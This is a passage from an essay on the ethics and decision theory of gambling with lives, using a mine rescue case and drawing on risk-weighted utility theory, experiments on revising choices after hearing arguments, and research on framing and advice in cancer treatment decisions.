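Someone who prefers the equal risks must think that the part in square brackets is positive. They therefore prefer an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death, which makes them risk-seeking. If they still prefer equal risks when *k* other people are sure to die, the same reasoning shows that they prefer an even chance of *k* or *k* + 2 deaths to *k* + 1 for certain. Someone who prefers equal risks whatever happens to everyone else is therefore risk-seeking at every number of deaths.

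Keeney's result conflicts with the wish to avoid catastrophes. A person who dreads large losses of life would rather accept one certain death than an even chance of none or two, so for them the part in square brackets is negative. No utility function over the number of deaths can express both this preference and a preference for equal risks. Most people in the 1982 survey by Hammerton and colleagues leaned towards avoiding catastrophe. They could accept Keeney's proof and conclude that they want equal risks less than they thought, at least when equality makes a disaster more likely.

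The result also depends on expected utility theory and on the assumption that only the number of deaths matters. Broome (1982), in *Equity in Risk Bearing*, argues that utility functions of this kind are incompatible with valuing fairness, and that the conclusion about risk-seeking is therefore invalid. In the kidney case, one patient dies whether or not the hospital tosses a coin, so a utility function over the number of deaths must rank the two procedures equally and can't represent the preferences of someone who values the fairness of the coin toss.

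I think this objection shows that the theorem can't be used to defend the gamble. Suppose two people could either draw lots to decide which of them dies, or each face an independent 50% risk. The procedures are equally fair. A person who wants equal risks because they are fair has no reason to prefer the independent risks, while a person with Keeney's utility function must prefer them. So someone can want people's risks to be equal without wanting to gamble on the number of deaths.

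### Equality after the event and solidarity

A lottery treats the miners equally beforehand, but it still leaves 40 alive and 60 dead. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguish the equity of the process, which depends on people's risks beforehand, from the equity of the resulting deaths. *Evaluating life or death prospects*, by the philosopher Luc Bovens and the economist Marc Fleurbaey, shows that both kinds of aim are easier to respect at once when the only outcomes are life and death. The all-or-nothing gamble is an extreme case, because everyone has the same chance and meets the same fate. Equality after the event is therefore a reason to prefer the gamble even if the alternative would choose the survivors by lottery.

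The obvious trouble is that the miners are also perfectly equal if they all die. Someone who values this kind of equality needs to value survival as well, and a simple formula shows how the two can fit together. Count each pair made up of one survivor and one victim as an inequality, and let *c* be the weight we give to such pairs. The value of saving *k* of the 100 miners is then

*k* − *c* × *k*(100 − *k*)/100

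The sure rescue is worth 40 − 24*c*. The gamble is worth 25, because neither of its outcomes contains any inequality. The rescuers should therefore gamble if *c* is more than 0.625. At that weight, rescuing a single miner while the other 99 die is worth only about 0.38 of a life. If *c* is much above 1, letting all 100 die is better than rescuing one, which hardly anyone would accept. The 25% gamble could therefore be defended this way, but only by someone prepared to say that a miner's rescue is worth much less when the others die.

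Solidarity offers a different reason to care about a shared fate. Yeo summarises an argument by the philosopher Frances Kamm that we might be obliged to give everyone a significant and proportionate chance of rescue instead of giving a smaller group a higher one. *Using Edge Cases to Disentangle Fairness and Solidarity in AI Ethics* (2021) distinguishes solidarity from fairness. A lottery for a scarce medical treatment is fair because every patient has an equal chance, but it doesn't show solidarity because it leaves some patients behind. The paper's extreme example comes from a Simone de Beauvoir play about a besieged town without enough food for everyone. Instead of feeding only some of its people, the town decides that they will all attack the enemy together, although the attack is probably suicidal.

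The people of the besieged town choose this for themselves, whereas a rescuer at the surface who gambles in the name of solidarity risks only the miners' lives. Solidarity also doesn't clearly favour the gamble. Celikates expected miners to choose the sure rescue because of their loyalty to one another, and a miner who would give up a place in the lift so that 40 colleagues could live shows no less solidarity than one who insists that they all take their chances together. The argument seems strong when the people in danger are committed to sharing one another's fate, but fairly weak when a rescuer assumes that commitment on their behalf.

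### Giving more weight to the best outcome

The defences so far say that some outcomes are better than the number of survivors suggests. Lara Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, leaves the outcomes alone and uses the risk function *r*(*p*) to change how a person combines them. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the weight that the person gives to the chance of doing at least that well. For a choice with two outcomes, this is

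value = worst + *r*(*p*) × (best − worst)

*Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), a post on a philosophy blog, illustrates the theory with *r*(*p*) = *p*², which suits a cautious person. The table compares this function with two others in the mine case, counting each life equally.

| Risk function | Value of the 25% gamble, in lives | Gamble if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| *p*² | 6 | 63% |
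| *p* (the same as expected value) | 25 | 40% |
| √*p* | 50 | 16% |

Three utility curves produced the same thresholds earlier, so a rescuer's choice in the mine can't show whether they value the last lives more or give more weight to the best case, though the two explanations differ. On Buchak's account, the extra weight isn't a mistake about probability, because a person with *r*(*p*) = √*p* knows that the gamble fails three times out of four. *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial* (Buchak, 2016) suggests thinking of the risk function as a balance between prudence and venturesomeness, and argues that a wide range of balances is rational, though some may be too extreme to be reasonable.

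In Buchak's example, a risk-inclined person gives the best 50% of outcomes a weight of 0.6 and the best 10% a weight of 0.2. These figures and the shape Buchak requires of such a weighting function put the weight on a 25% chance between 0.35 and 0.40. This person would therefore value the gamble at 35 to 40 lives and would at best be indifferent between the two plans. To prefer the gamble, they would need its chance of success to exceed a threshold somewhere between 25% and 30%.

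Rescuers who use this theory can change their plans for no good reason. Suppose there is an even chance that the flood will recede by itself and everyone will survive. If it doesn't, the rescuers will have to choose between saving 40 people and taking the 25% gamble. They agree on a plan in advance, using *r*(*p*) = √*p*. Planning the sure rescue gives them at least 40 survivors and an even chance of 100, which is worth 40 + 60 × √0.5, or about 82. Planning the gamble gives them a 62.5% chance of 100 survivors, which is worth 100 × √0.625, or about 79. So they plan the sure rescue. But if the water keeps rising, the gamble is then worth 50 and the sure rescue 40, and they want to switch.

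The rescuers knew that the water might keep rising, and they have learned nothing new about either plan. Carlsmith shows how a person whose preferences shift like this could pay to change plans before an event and then pay again to change back. A defender of Buchak's theory can answer that the rescuers should make a plan and stick to it. That would avoid the wasted payments, but it requires them to carry out a rescue they would no longer choose.

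A more serious objection in the mine case is that the rescuers are risking other people's lives, whereas the medical trial volunteers in Buchak's paper risk their own health. A taste for risk seems a good enough reason to gamble with your own future, but a poor reason to lower a stranger's chance of survival from 40% to 25%. Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences ...*, accepts for the sake of argument that risk aversion may be rational in general, but argues that it is unjustified when a person's preferences are altruistic. Snowden's argument is about caution, but it seems to apply equally to boldness. Buchak's own later work, as Yeo describes it, supports erring on the side of caution when we don't know what risks the affected people would accept, which in the mine means choosing the sure rescue.

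### How far below the break-even chance

When both plans save the same number of people on average, any of these reasons could be enough to favor the gamble. The harder question is what to do when the gamble saves fewer. The economist Rajiv Sethi raised it in reply to Robeyns. Sethi also preferred the gamble for the sake of equality when both plans saved 50 people on average, but asked what we should do if its chance of success were 45%, or 20%. The point at which someone switches to the sure rescue shows how much equality is worth to them. Another reader, who said they should perhaps not be in charge of emergencies, would probably gamble even at 33%, which would save 17 fewer people on average.

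The philosopher Chris Bertram, replying to the same post, argued that certainty is at best useful as a means, whereas treating people equally might be good in itself. If so, we might have to accept fewer expected survivors. He compared a plan that would certainly save a million people with one that would give two million people an equal chance of being saved and save 999,999 of them on average. Choosing the second plan would sacrifice one expected life in a million, and Bertram wasn't sure how much larger a sacrifice equality could justify.

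For the mine, the arguments give these limits:

| Reason for gambling | What it requires | Gamble if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances, only to break ties | The 40 survivors are already fixed | Exactly 40% is enough |
| Equal chances, valued at their square root | The 40 survivors are already fixed | 16% |
| Keeney's theorem | Only the number of deaths matters | Somewhere below 40% |
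| Equality after the event | Saving one person is never worse than saving nobody | About 16% at the lowest |
| Buchak's example of a risk-inclined person | The rescuers may apply their own attitude to risk | 25% to 30% |
| Risk function √*p* | The same | 16% |

The figure of 16% recurs because each of those formulas squares 40%, so the three arguments don't support it independently. It isn't a natural minimum either. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) extends Buchak's theory so that a person can give infinite weight to the best possible outcome. Such a person would gamble in the mine at any chance above zero, even one in a million, and would still never choose an option that was plainly worse. The rescuers therefore can't use consistency alone to decide how low a chance to accept. Kamm's condition that the chance must be significant would rule out one in a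 million, but it leaves open whether 25% is high enough.

Accepting odds as low as 25% is easier to justify when the survivors are already fixed, because 60 people would otherwise have no chance. Even then, drawing lots between the plans gives them some chance with a much smaller loss of expected lives. If a lottery can choose the survivors, the rescuers have to explain to every miner why they accepted a worse chance of saving that miner's life. They could say that a shared fate matters more, but it's hard to see why miners who don't already believe that should accept it.

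One of Robeyns's readers suggested asking the miners. If they chose the sure rescue, they could also decide among themselves how to pick who would get out.

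## What people do when shown the argument

An adviser could ask the person in charge as well as the miners. If that person wants the 25% gamble, the adviser can explain the case against it and see whether they still want it. The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed this as a general test of rationality. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) report in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Gilboa counts behaviour as rational for a person if they don't wish to change it after seeing it analysed. A rescuer who drops the gamble on learning that it loses 15 lives on average was making a mistake by their own standards, so the adviser was right to speak up. If the rescuer understands the point and still wants to gamble, the choice looks more like a value than a mistake.

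### Who accepts Savage's axiom?

Slovic and Tversky ran an early version of this test in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). The axiom, from the statistician Leonard Savage, is a form of the independence rule. They gave 29 people Allais's two choices about money. According to Dietrich and colleagues, 59% gave the answers Allais expected, which break the axiom, and the rest followed it.

Each person then read an argument against their own answers. Those who had broken the axiom read a case for it by a fictional Dr S, while those who had followed it read a defence of Allais's answers by a fictional Dr A. Everyone then chose again. Most people in both groups kept their original answers, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive than Dr S. (Mongin (2019) gives the 59%, or 17 people, as the share choosing Allais's way after the arguments instead of before them.)

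Twenty-nine people are too few to show which argument is better. Economists have since repeated the test with 147 people and real money. Of the 60 who had broken the axiom, 32 followed it after reading the case for it. But of the 87 who had followed it, 31 switched to Allais's answers after reading a defence of those answers. The share who broke the axiom stayed at about four in ten. So arguments can change many people's minds without moving the group towards the standard theory, and when an adviser presents only one side, a change of mind is weak evidence that that side is right.

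Slovic and Tversky also ran a second experiment, in which 39 other people scored the two arguments before making any choices. According to Mongin, the scores tended to favour Allais's argument, but the choices clearly followed Savage's axiom. Slovic and Tversky couldn't reconcile this with their first experiment and drew no overall conclusion. The second experiment at least suggests that people can find an argument convincing and not act on it.

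### Savage's own change of mind

In May 1952 Savage presented his theory at a conference in Paris, and over lunch Allais asked him to make the two choices. Savage's answers broke his own axiom. Two years later he wrote that he had reversed one of them and so "corrected an error", although he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his original answers.

A different layout changed his mind. It works like this in the version with 100 tickets given earlier:

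| Tickets | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,400 | Nothing |
| 2 to 34 | $2,400 | $2,500 |
| 35 to 100, first choice | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| 35 to 100, second choice | Nothing | Nothing |

Tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever option you pick, so Savage concluded that he should choose the safer option both times.

Dietrich and colleagues think this reasoning is coherent, but they deny that it reveals a mistake in Savage's first answers. Allais's original wording gave every prize and every probability, and nothing suggests that Savage misread them. Allais used different figures from those in the table, and the second choice he gave Savage was between an 89% and a 90% chance of winning nothing, a difference that hardly seems to matter when put that way. In a table like the one above, ticket 1 stands out. Savage trusted the table because his theory describes choices in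 that way. Someone without his theory might follow the same steps, notice the same conflict and keep the other answer.

Savage's own example has the same gap. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. Then he realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Savage calls the temptation an error, but he doesn't explain why the second way of looking at the price is right.

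An adviser at the mine faces this difficulty too. The adviser can describe the gamble as 15 extra deaths on average, which emphasizes its drawback, or as the only plan that might save everyone, which emphasizes its benefit. A rescuer who changes their mind after hearing one description may change it back after hearing the other.

### Conflicting answers about lives

In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky described people who gave conflicting answers to the two versions of the disease problem within a few minutes. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, these people were typically puzzled. Even after rereading the problems, they still wanted the sure rescue when the question was about lives saved and the gamble when it was about lives lost, but they also wanted to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky compared the effect to an optical illusion, which doesn't go away when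 you learn that it is one.

They gave no figures, so we can't tell how common this reaction was. The reaction also doesn't fit Gilboa's test very well, because these people neither disowned their choices nor stood by them in a way anyone could act on. An adviser could tell them that they have to give something up, but not which answer to drop, since the two options are equal in expected lives.

Advice can remove the inconsistency without settling who is right. In 2001, Druckman, whose mixed description of the disease problem came up earlier, told some participants which political party backed each programme. Many followed a party they trusted, and the wording then influenced them much less. But they were relying on an endorsement rather than an argument, and would presumably have chosen either programme if their party had backed it.

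In 1999, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested the effect of arguments more directly, using a range of well-known reasoning problems. They started from the idea in Slovic and Tversky's paper that people should accept a sound rule more as they understand it better. They checked whether more able and more reflective people followed the standard rules more often. They also showed people arguments for and against the standard answers, then gave them the problems again. Some of the usual departures from the standard rules fitted the idea, but several others did not. The results therefore support some of the rules, and each rule has to be tested separately.

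### A larger share of a smaller group

The clearest case of people rejecting their own choice about lives comes from Bartels's 2006 experiments, in which people preferred saving 225 of 300 people to saving 230 of 920. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* explains that Bartels found this preference even when people saw both options together and could tell that their choice saved fewer lives. Afterwards, Bartels asked how much weight the number saved and the proportion saved should have. People recognised that the proportion should not outweigh the number in these cases, although it had done so in their own choices.

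*Proportion dominance in valuing lives* then tests whether the preference comes from a lack of careful thought. In the first of two studies, 100 psychology students decided, for example, whether to send the only fire engine to save all 10 people in a small house or 11 of the 100 people in a large one. Across this problem and two similar ones about animals, students chose to save the smaller number 35% of the time. When both options saved 10, they chose the larger proportion 62% of the time, so most of them seem to have relied on proportions only when the numbers saved were equal.

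The students also played a game in which they won by drawing a red ball. Some people prefer a tray with 9 red balls out of 100 to a tray with 1 out of 10, although the second gives a better chance. This is the opposite mistake, because it ignores proportions. The students who gave up lives for a better proportion were more likely to make this mistake, and they also decided faster. So they don't seem to have cared especially about proportions, and may just have chosen whichever answer came to mind first.

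The second study used ten problems and 104 people recruited online. In five of the problems, the option that saved a larger proportion saved fewer in total, and people still chose it 52% of the time. The more often people chose it, the lower they tended to score on tests of reflection and numeracy. Only one of the five problems was about human lives. The others were about songbirds, otters, fish and jobs.

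These are correlations, and nobody in either study was asked to think again. Earlier findings are also mixed. In 2008, Stanovich and West found no link with university entrance scores, and another study that year found that people with a more precise sense of number were more likely to choose the larger proportion, even though it saved fewer lives. Still, Bartels's participants conceded the principle when asked, which is good evidence that people would welcome an adviser who pointed out the five lost lives.

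That doesn't apply directly to the mine. If 225 people are saved instead of 230, five more people certainly die, and the only gain is a better-looking fraction. The gamble saves fewer people on average but might save everyone. A person could agree that 230 survivors are better than 225 and still deny that an average should decide a single rescue.

### Choosing the rule first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, compared people's choices with rules those people had said they wanted to follow, whereas Slovic and Tversky's participants had to react to someone else's argument. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw six rules from decision theory, including independence and transitivity. For each rule, they said whether they wanted it to determine their choices or preferred to choose for themselves. About 85% picked the rule.

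Participants then chose between gambles with prizes of up to $30. Many of the gambles came from earlier studies in which people had broken the rules. People who had picked a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't. Finally, the researchers showed each participant every conflict between a rule they had picked and a choice they had made. The participant could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

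Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. In another 37%, participants changed nothing, keeping both the rule and the choice that broke it. Some of them may have been tired, because people left conflicts alone more often towards the end. In the main experiment, however, that difference could be due to chance.

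Independence, the rule that matters most for expected utility, did worse than average. Although 83% of participants wanted to follow it, they changed their choices to fit it in only about a third of the conflicts. The most common response was to leave the conflict unresolved.

### Insight or pressure

People may change an answer because they see that it was wrong, or because an expert seems to expect it. Early studies had trouble distinguishing these two reasons. In 1968, the decision researcher Kenneth MacCrimmon gave 38 business people several problems, including a variant of Allais's. When he then interviewed them about their answers, they moved towards the standard rules. Mongin points out that people may mistake a researcher's clarification for persuasion, and says that Slovic and Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices for this reason.

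In 1979, MacCrimmon and Larsson asked 19 people to score a long list of rules from 0 to 10. Rules based on expected utility averaged above 5, but so did a rule for preferring certainty in some circumstances, which contradicts them. Mongin sees this as a sign that people tend to agree with whatever rule they are shown.

Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to measure the pressure by including reversed rules that nobody should want. Reversed transitivity, for example, tells someone who prefers A to B and B to C to choose C over A. Only about one participant in ten picked rules like these, so most people weren't agreeing to everything. The researchers also ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people, which concentrated on independence and its reverse. The table shows what people did when their choices conflicted with a rule they had picked. (In the remaining cases, they made some other change.)

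| Rule | Changed their choices to fit it | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Reversed independence, laboratory | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Online participants were just as likely to change their choices to fit the reversed rule as to fit the real one. The comparison is imperfect because only a quarter of them picked the reversed rule, and they were probably among the least attentive. But the result means we can't assume that someone who changes a choice to fit a rule on the screen has understood something.

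Scores on the test of reflection also suggest that the revisions did not come from insight, which should have made the highest scorers the most willing to follow independence. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the rule in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%, while those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%. A more charitable reading is that people who find a choice hard are glad to have a rule to guide them. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had also been the most troubling to make.

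Two studies from 2026 make the original conclusion look too strong. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the experiment and ran a new one with 451 people. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the rules, but found that people treat violations of only two of the six as mistakes. One is transitivity. The other is that if you choose an option from a set of three, you should still choose it when one of the other two is removed. They found no evidence that people see violations of independence as mistakes, though this evidence is less direct because the new experiment concentrated on the rule about removing an option. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken the more complicated rules, even when someone points it out. If so, people who keep their choice have not always understood the argument and rejected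 it.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, dropped the reversed rules from the earlier design, which may have made the real ones look better by comparison. They let participants revisit all their choices, not only those that caused conflicts, and laid out the gambles to show what each option would pay in the same circumstances. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if the person kept it and ended up rejecting the rule. Nearly 70% of the violations that fitted either definition were intentional.

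The layout gives people a reason to break the rules by showing them what they might regret. In one problem, the first gamble gives at least as good a chance as the second of winning any given amount or more, so it is the better choice under the standard theory. But there is a 20% chance that it pays nothing when the other would have paid €30. Someone who dreads that outcome may choose the worse gamble on purpose. Herweg and colleagues picked problems in which regret was likely to matter, so the 70% doesn't measure how often people deliberately break the rules in general. It does show that many people will stand by a violation when they can see a reason for it.

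### From money to lives

Most of the careful experiments on revised choices involve small sums of money, and the evidence about lives is thinner. Kahneman and Tversky's report has no figures, Druckman tested endorsements instead of arguments, and Bartels's problems involved no risk. In these studies, nobody who preferred a gamble that saves fewer lives on average was shown that difference and asked to choose again.

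The results for money may not predict what such people would do. Breaking independence with a $30 prize violates an abstract rule that is hard to explain. The expected loss of life from the gamble in the mine is easier to understand, which might make insight more likely. But rescuers would probably also feel more pressure, because being told that a choice leads to 15 more deaths on average sounds like a moral accusation.

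A good test would separate slips from considered choices. Among people who chose the gamble, one group could read the case for the sure rescue, a second could read that case and the best defence of gambling, and a third could read nothing before choosing again. Researchers could then ask everyone to explain both sides in their own words, and a week later offer them the same choice worded differently. If people in the second group could explain that the gamble saves fewer lives on average and still chose it under both wordings, their choice would be hard to call a slip.

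## Patients who gamble with their own lives, and how doctors advise them

Cancer patients often have to choose between a safer treatment and a riskier one, with their own lives at stake. Doctors have advised them on such choices for decades, and researchers have studied what patients want and how they react to the advice.

### Surgery or radiation for lung cancer

In the 1970s, a patient with operable lung cancer could have surgery or radiation. Surgery gave a better chance of living for many years, but the operation killed some patients. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients and found that they strongly disliked any risk of dying immediately. When the researchers combined these attitudes with the survival figures, radiation seemed to be the better choice for several of the patients.

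O'Brien (1986), in *What Are My Chances Doctor?*, reports that 33% of surgery patients were alive after five years, compared with 21% of radiation patients. But 10% of surgery patients died during or soon after the operation, and for about the first two years radiation patients were more likely to be alive.

A questionnaire from 1982, which Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, reproduce, used very similar numbers. They work out like this for 100 patients:

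| What happens | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Die during treatment or just after | 10 | 0 |
| Die later in the first year | 22 | 23 |
| Die between one and five years | 34 | 55 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Suppose patients in the second row live for six months, those in the third row for three years and those in the last row for ten years. Surgery then gives an average of 4.5 years and radiation 4.0, so a patient who wants the longest life on average should choose surgery.

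Now take a patient who says that one certain year would be as good as an even chance of ten years or immediate death. (McNeil and colleagues asked about even chances of this kind.) If immediate death is worth 0 to this patient and ten years is worth 1, one year must be worth 0.5. A smooth curve through those points makes six months worth about 0.41 and three years about 0.70. The expected utilities are:

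- Surgery: 0.22 × 0.41 + 0.34 × 0.70 + 0.34 × 1 = 0.67
- Radiation: 0.23 × 0.41 + 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 1 = 0.70

The next year may matter more to a patient than a year much later, perhaps because they have a child about to be born or a business to hand over. Radiation is better for this patient, even though they would live about seven months less on average than with surgery. A doctor who recommends surgery because more surgery patients are alive after five years is assuming that the patient doesn't have this preference.

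With these figures, surgery is recommended for patients who would need more than about 2.4 certain years to give up the even chance. The recommendation therefore depends on one answer to a frightening question, and Bursztajn and Hamm (1982), in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, doubt that the answer is reliable. They suspect that patients might seem less cautious if the bad outcome were death in a week instead of immediate death. A patient with a religious rule against suicide might refuse any even chance of dying at once, and so seem more afraid of risk than they are. Another might prefer a quick death in surgery to a slow one, but a question about length of life wouldn't reveal this. Bursztajn and Hamm suggest comparing several methods, including an ordinary conversation with a doctor the patient trusts. Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein (2005), in *Making Better Decisions*, similarly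 report that treatment recommendations often vary with how researchers ask about preferences.

Patients also care about more than how long they live. In 1981, McNeil and colleagues asked healthy volunteers about cancer of the larynx. Surgery gave a 60% chance of surviving three years but took away normal speech, while radiation preserved the voice and gave a 30% to 40% chance. A fifth of the volunteers chose radiation.

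### Survival rates and death rates

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil and colleagues (1982) used a questionnaire to test whether how treatments are described affects which one people choose. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer. Some read how many people survive each treatment, and others read how many die.

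Overall, 18% chose radiation when they read about survival and 44% when they read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman report that the effect was no smaller for experienced doctors than for patients. *Puzzle*, a teaching page about the experiment, reports that 84% of the doctors chose surgery under survival wording and 50% under mortality wording. If those figures are right, the doctors were, if anything, slightly more sensitive to wording than the whole group. Surgery was also more attractive when the questionnaire named the treatments, and when it gave life expectancy instead of the chances of being alive at various times.

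In the disease problem, reading about deaths makes people more likely to choose the gamble. Here it made them less likely to choose surgery, the option with the immediate risk. Later studies also found this reversed pattern, and *Numbers do not add up*, a paper on the wording of medical treatments, tries to explain it.

The zero effect offers one explanation. In the disease problem, only the gamble might lead to no deaths. In the lung cancer problem, no one dies during radiation treatment, so the zero belongs to the option that is safer at first. Tversky and Kahneman think cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems more important than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. If so, mentioning deaths draws attention to whichever option offers a zero, rather than making people bolder in general.

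These were imagined illnesses, and wording may matter less when people are really ill. Siminoff and Fetting, in *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, studied how 100 breast cancer patients and their doctors decided on further treatment. They found no significant link between how doctors worded the outcomes and either the treatment patients chose or whether they accepted the doctor's recommendation. But the doctors tended to describe outcomes in similar ways, so the study can't rule out that bigger differences in wording would have had an effect.

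### The value of hope

Like the lung cancer patients, most patients in a 1981 study by Eraker and Sox wanted to avoid a gamble. O'Brien describes the study, in which roughly 380 patients chose between imaginary drugs for a serious chronic illness. 61% preferred one extra year of life for certain to an even chance of two extra years, and 69% preferred two certain years to an even chance of four. The patients had evidently understood the questions, since 94% preferred a certain year to an even chance of the same year. When the drugs shortened life, patients chose the certain option only 37% of the time on average.

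In *How Cancer Patients Value Hope*, Lakdawalla, Romley and colleagues (2012) found that patients strongly preferred to gamble, even though the question was about gaining time. They surveyed 150 people in treatment for melanoma, breast cancer and other solid tumours. According to The Oncology Pharmacist's *Risky Oncology Treatments With Larger Rewards Preferred by Patients*, the "safe bet" would keep patients alive for 18 months but no longer. The alternative, which the researchers called a hopeful gamble, offered a similar average survival with a chance of living much longer, and 77% of patients chose it. HealthWorks Collective, a health policy site, reports that the researchers also asked how much patients would pay for the treatment they preferred.

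These patients may have been more willing to gamble than Eraker and Sox's because, as the Schaeffer Center's *Issues in Cancer Care* (2012) suggests, people with a fatal disease and little time left may have less to lose. The safe bet also ruled out living beyond 18 months, so only the gamble offers a chance to a patient who wants to see a daughter finish school in three years. A goal can also be a reason for caution, as it is for the lung cancer patient who wants to be alive next spring. Someone's attitude to risk can therefore depend on what they want the time for, which an adviser can find out only by asking.

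The 77% figure doesn't show how much life expectancy patients would give up for a chance of long survival, because the options had similar average survival. The patients also weren't choosing real treatments. The researchers concluded that assessments of new drugs should count hope as a benefit or accept higher costs near the end of life. Drug companies would gain from either change, so the size of the benefit to patients needs better evidence than one survey of 150 people.

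It is also unclear whether hope is a separate benefit. Ordinary expected utility theory already implies that a patient who values later years more than earlier ones will prefer the gamble, so adding a bonus for hope could count the same preference twice. Not all patients prefer the gamble, either. ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, discusses later research in *How Much Is Hope Worth?*, which urges policy makers to note how diverse patients' preferences are. A single premium for hope would overstate what the treatment is worth to patients who would rather have the certain 18 months.

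### What decision aids do

For a long time, doctors decided how much patients should know about such choices. In 1974, Amy Sidaway had an operation for neck and shoulder pain that carried a 1% to 2% risk of damage to her spinal cord or nerve roots. The operation left her paralysed. According to the trial judge, her surgeon had mentioned the risk to the nerves but not the smaller risk of paralysis. O'Brien recounts that Sidaway lost her case in the House of Lords, where most of the judges left disclosure to doctors' clinical judgement. Lord Scarman argued that doctors should have a duty to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant. The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in 2015.

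Patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites, go further than disclosure. They explain the options, give the chances of each outcome and help patients work out what matters to them. Good aids use numbers because words are vague. In a 1967 experiment that O'Brien cites, people's interpretations of "probable" ranged from a 1% to a 99% chance.

The numbers should also be absolute, because "halves your risk" could mean a drop from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. WNIJ (2016), a public radio station in Illinois, reported on an aid that shows a theatre of 1,000 people. If they all have an irregular heartbeat and take the blood thinner warfarin, the drug prevents six strokes and 12 people have major bleeding. Andrew Lazris, one of the aid's creators, said that patients who see the picture tend not to want the treatment, though some react differently to a one-in-a-thousand chance.

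Many decision aids give both survival and death rates so that neither wording decides the choice, but the result isn't always halfway between the two. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people were more likely to choose surgery if they saw survival rates, with or without death rates, than if they saw only death rates. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a 2020 review, includes an experiment with a similar pattern, in which people found a harsher but more effective treatment less desirable when they read only the negative wording than when they read the positive wording or both. In another study from the review, people were less likely to want chemotherapy added to hormone therapy if their picture showed only survival than if it also showed deaths and their causes. There may be no perfectly neutral way to present the figures,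 but patients who have seen both rates at least know that they describe the same treatment.

The last part of a decision aid covers the patient's values. For lung cancer, it might include questions about how much the patient fears dying in surgery and whether they hope to live until a particular date. A Cochrane review updated in 2024 pooled 209 studies of decision aids, with more than 100,000 participants. People who used the aids knew more about their options, judged the chances more accurately and were more likely to choose an option that matched their values. These results suggest that aids help patients whose preferences are unclear or rest on a misunderstanding, but they don't settle how a doctor should answer a well-informed patient who asks, "What would you do?"

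### When the doctor won't recommend anything

Some doctors avoid that question because they don't want to influence the patient. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,867 participants, on how people react to this. In the first, 196 people in Chicago parks imagined choosing between two medical procedures, neither of which was clearly better. The doctor explained that both had risks, then either recommended one or said the choice was theirs.

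Participants rated the doctor who made a recommendation as more helpful (4.58 against 4.04 out of 7) and more competent (5.08 against 4.68) than the doctor who did not, and about equally ethical. The 127 real doctors who predicted how patients would react were split roughly evenly.

Kassirer and colleagues call a recommendation "paternalistic", but this is a mild use of the word, because the patient was still free to choose. In terms of what an adviser at the mine could do, the doctor was arguing for an option without correcting anyone. The result also held up when they changed the situation:

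- **Seeing both doctors.** When participants compared the two side by side, 67.5% chose the one who made a recommendation.
- **Not asking for advice.** People still preferred the doctor who recommended something when they hadn't asked what to do.
- **More help.** If the adviser went through similar cases and helped people reach their own decision, the gap in helpfulness fell by about half but didn't disappear.

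In the final experiment, 805 people chose between two raffles with real prizes, with advice from a supposed expert. On average, they rated the expert about the same with or without a recommendation. Those who found the choice difficult preferred an expert who made one, but those who found it easy didn't, and some of their ratings tended to favor an expert who made none. The medical scenarios described people who were already torn, so their results may not apply to a patient who firmly wants surgery or a rescuer who firmly wants the gamble.

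All these experiments measured what people thought of the adviser, and a popular adviser can still give bad advice. In the experiment on extra help, about 92% of people who received a recommendation said they would follow it, although the scenarios gave no clear reason to prefer either option. A doctor who says "I would have the operation" may therefore be making the patient's decision, possibly based on the doctor's own attitude to risk. The lung cancer patient in the earlier calculation would be worse off following that advice. A doctor could reduce this danger by first asking about the patient's aims and then recommending whatever fits them, for example, "If getting through the next year matters most to you, I would choose radiation."

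### From patients to miners

Medical training didn't protect doctors from the effects of wording, so an adviser at the mine should look at both the number saved and the number lost before forming a view. If the person in charge is torn between the plans, they will probably welcome a recommendation and may well follow it. Asking what they hope to achieve could reveal whether they want to save as many miners as possible or can't bear to leave anyone behind.

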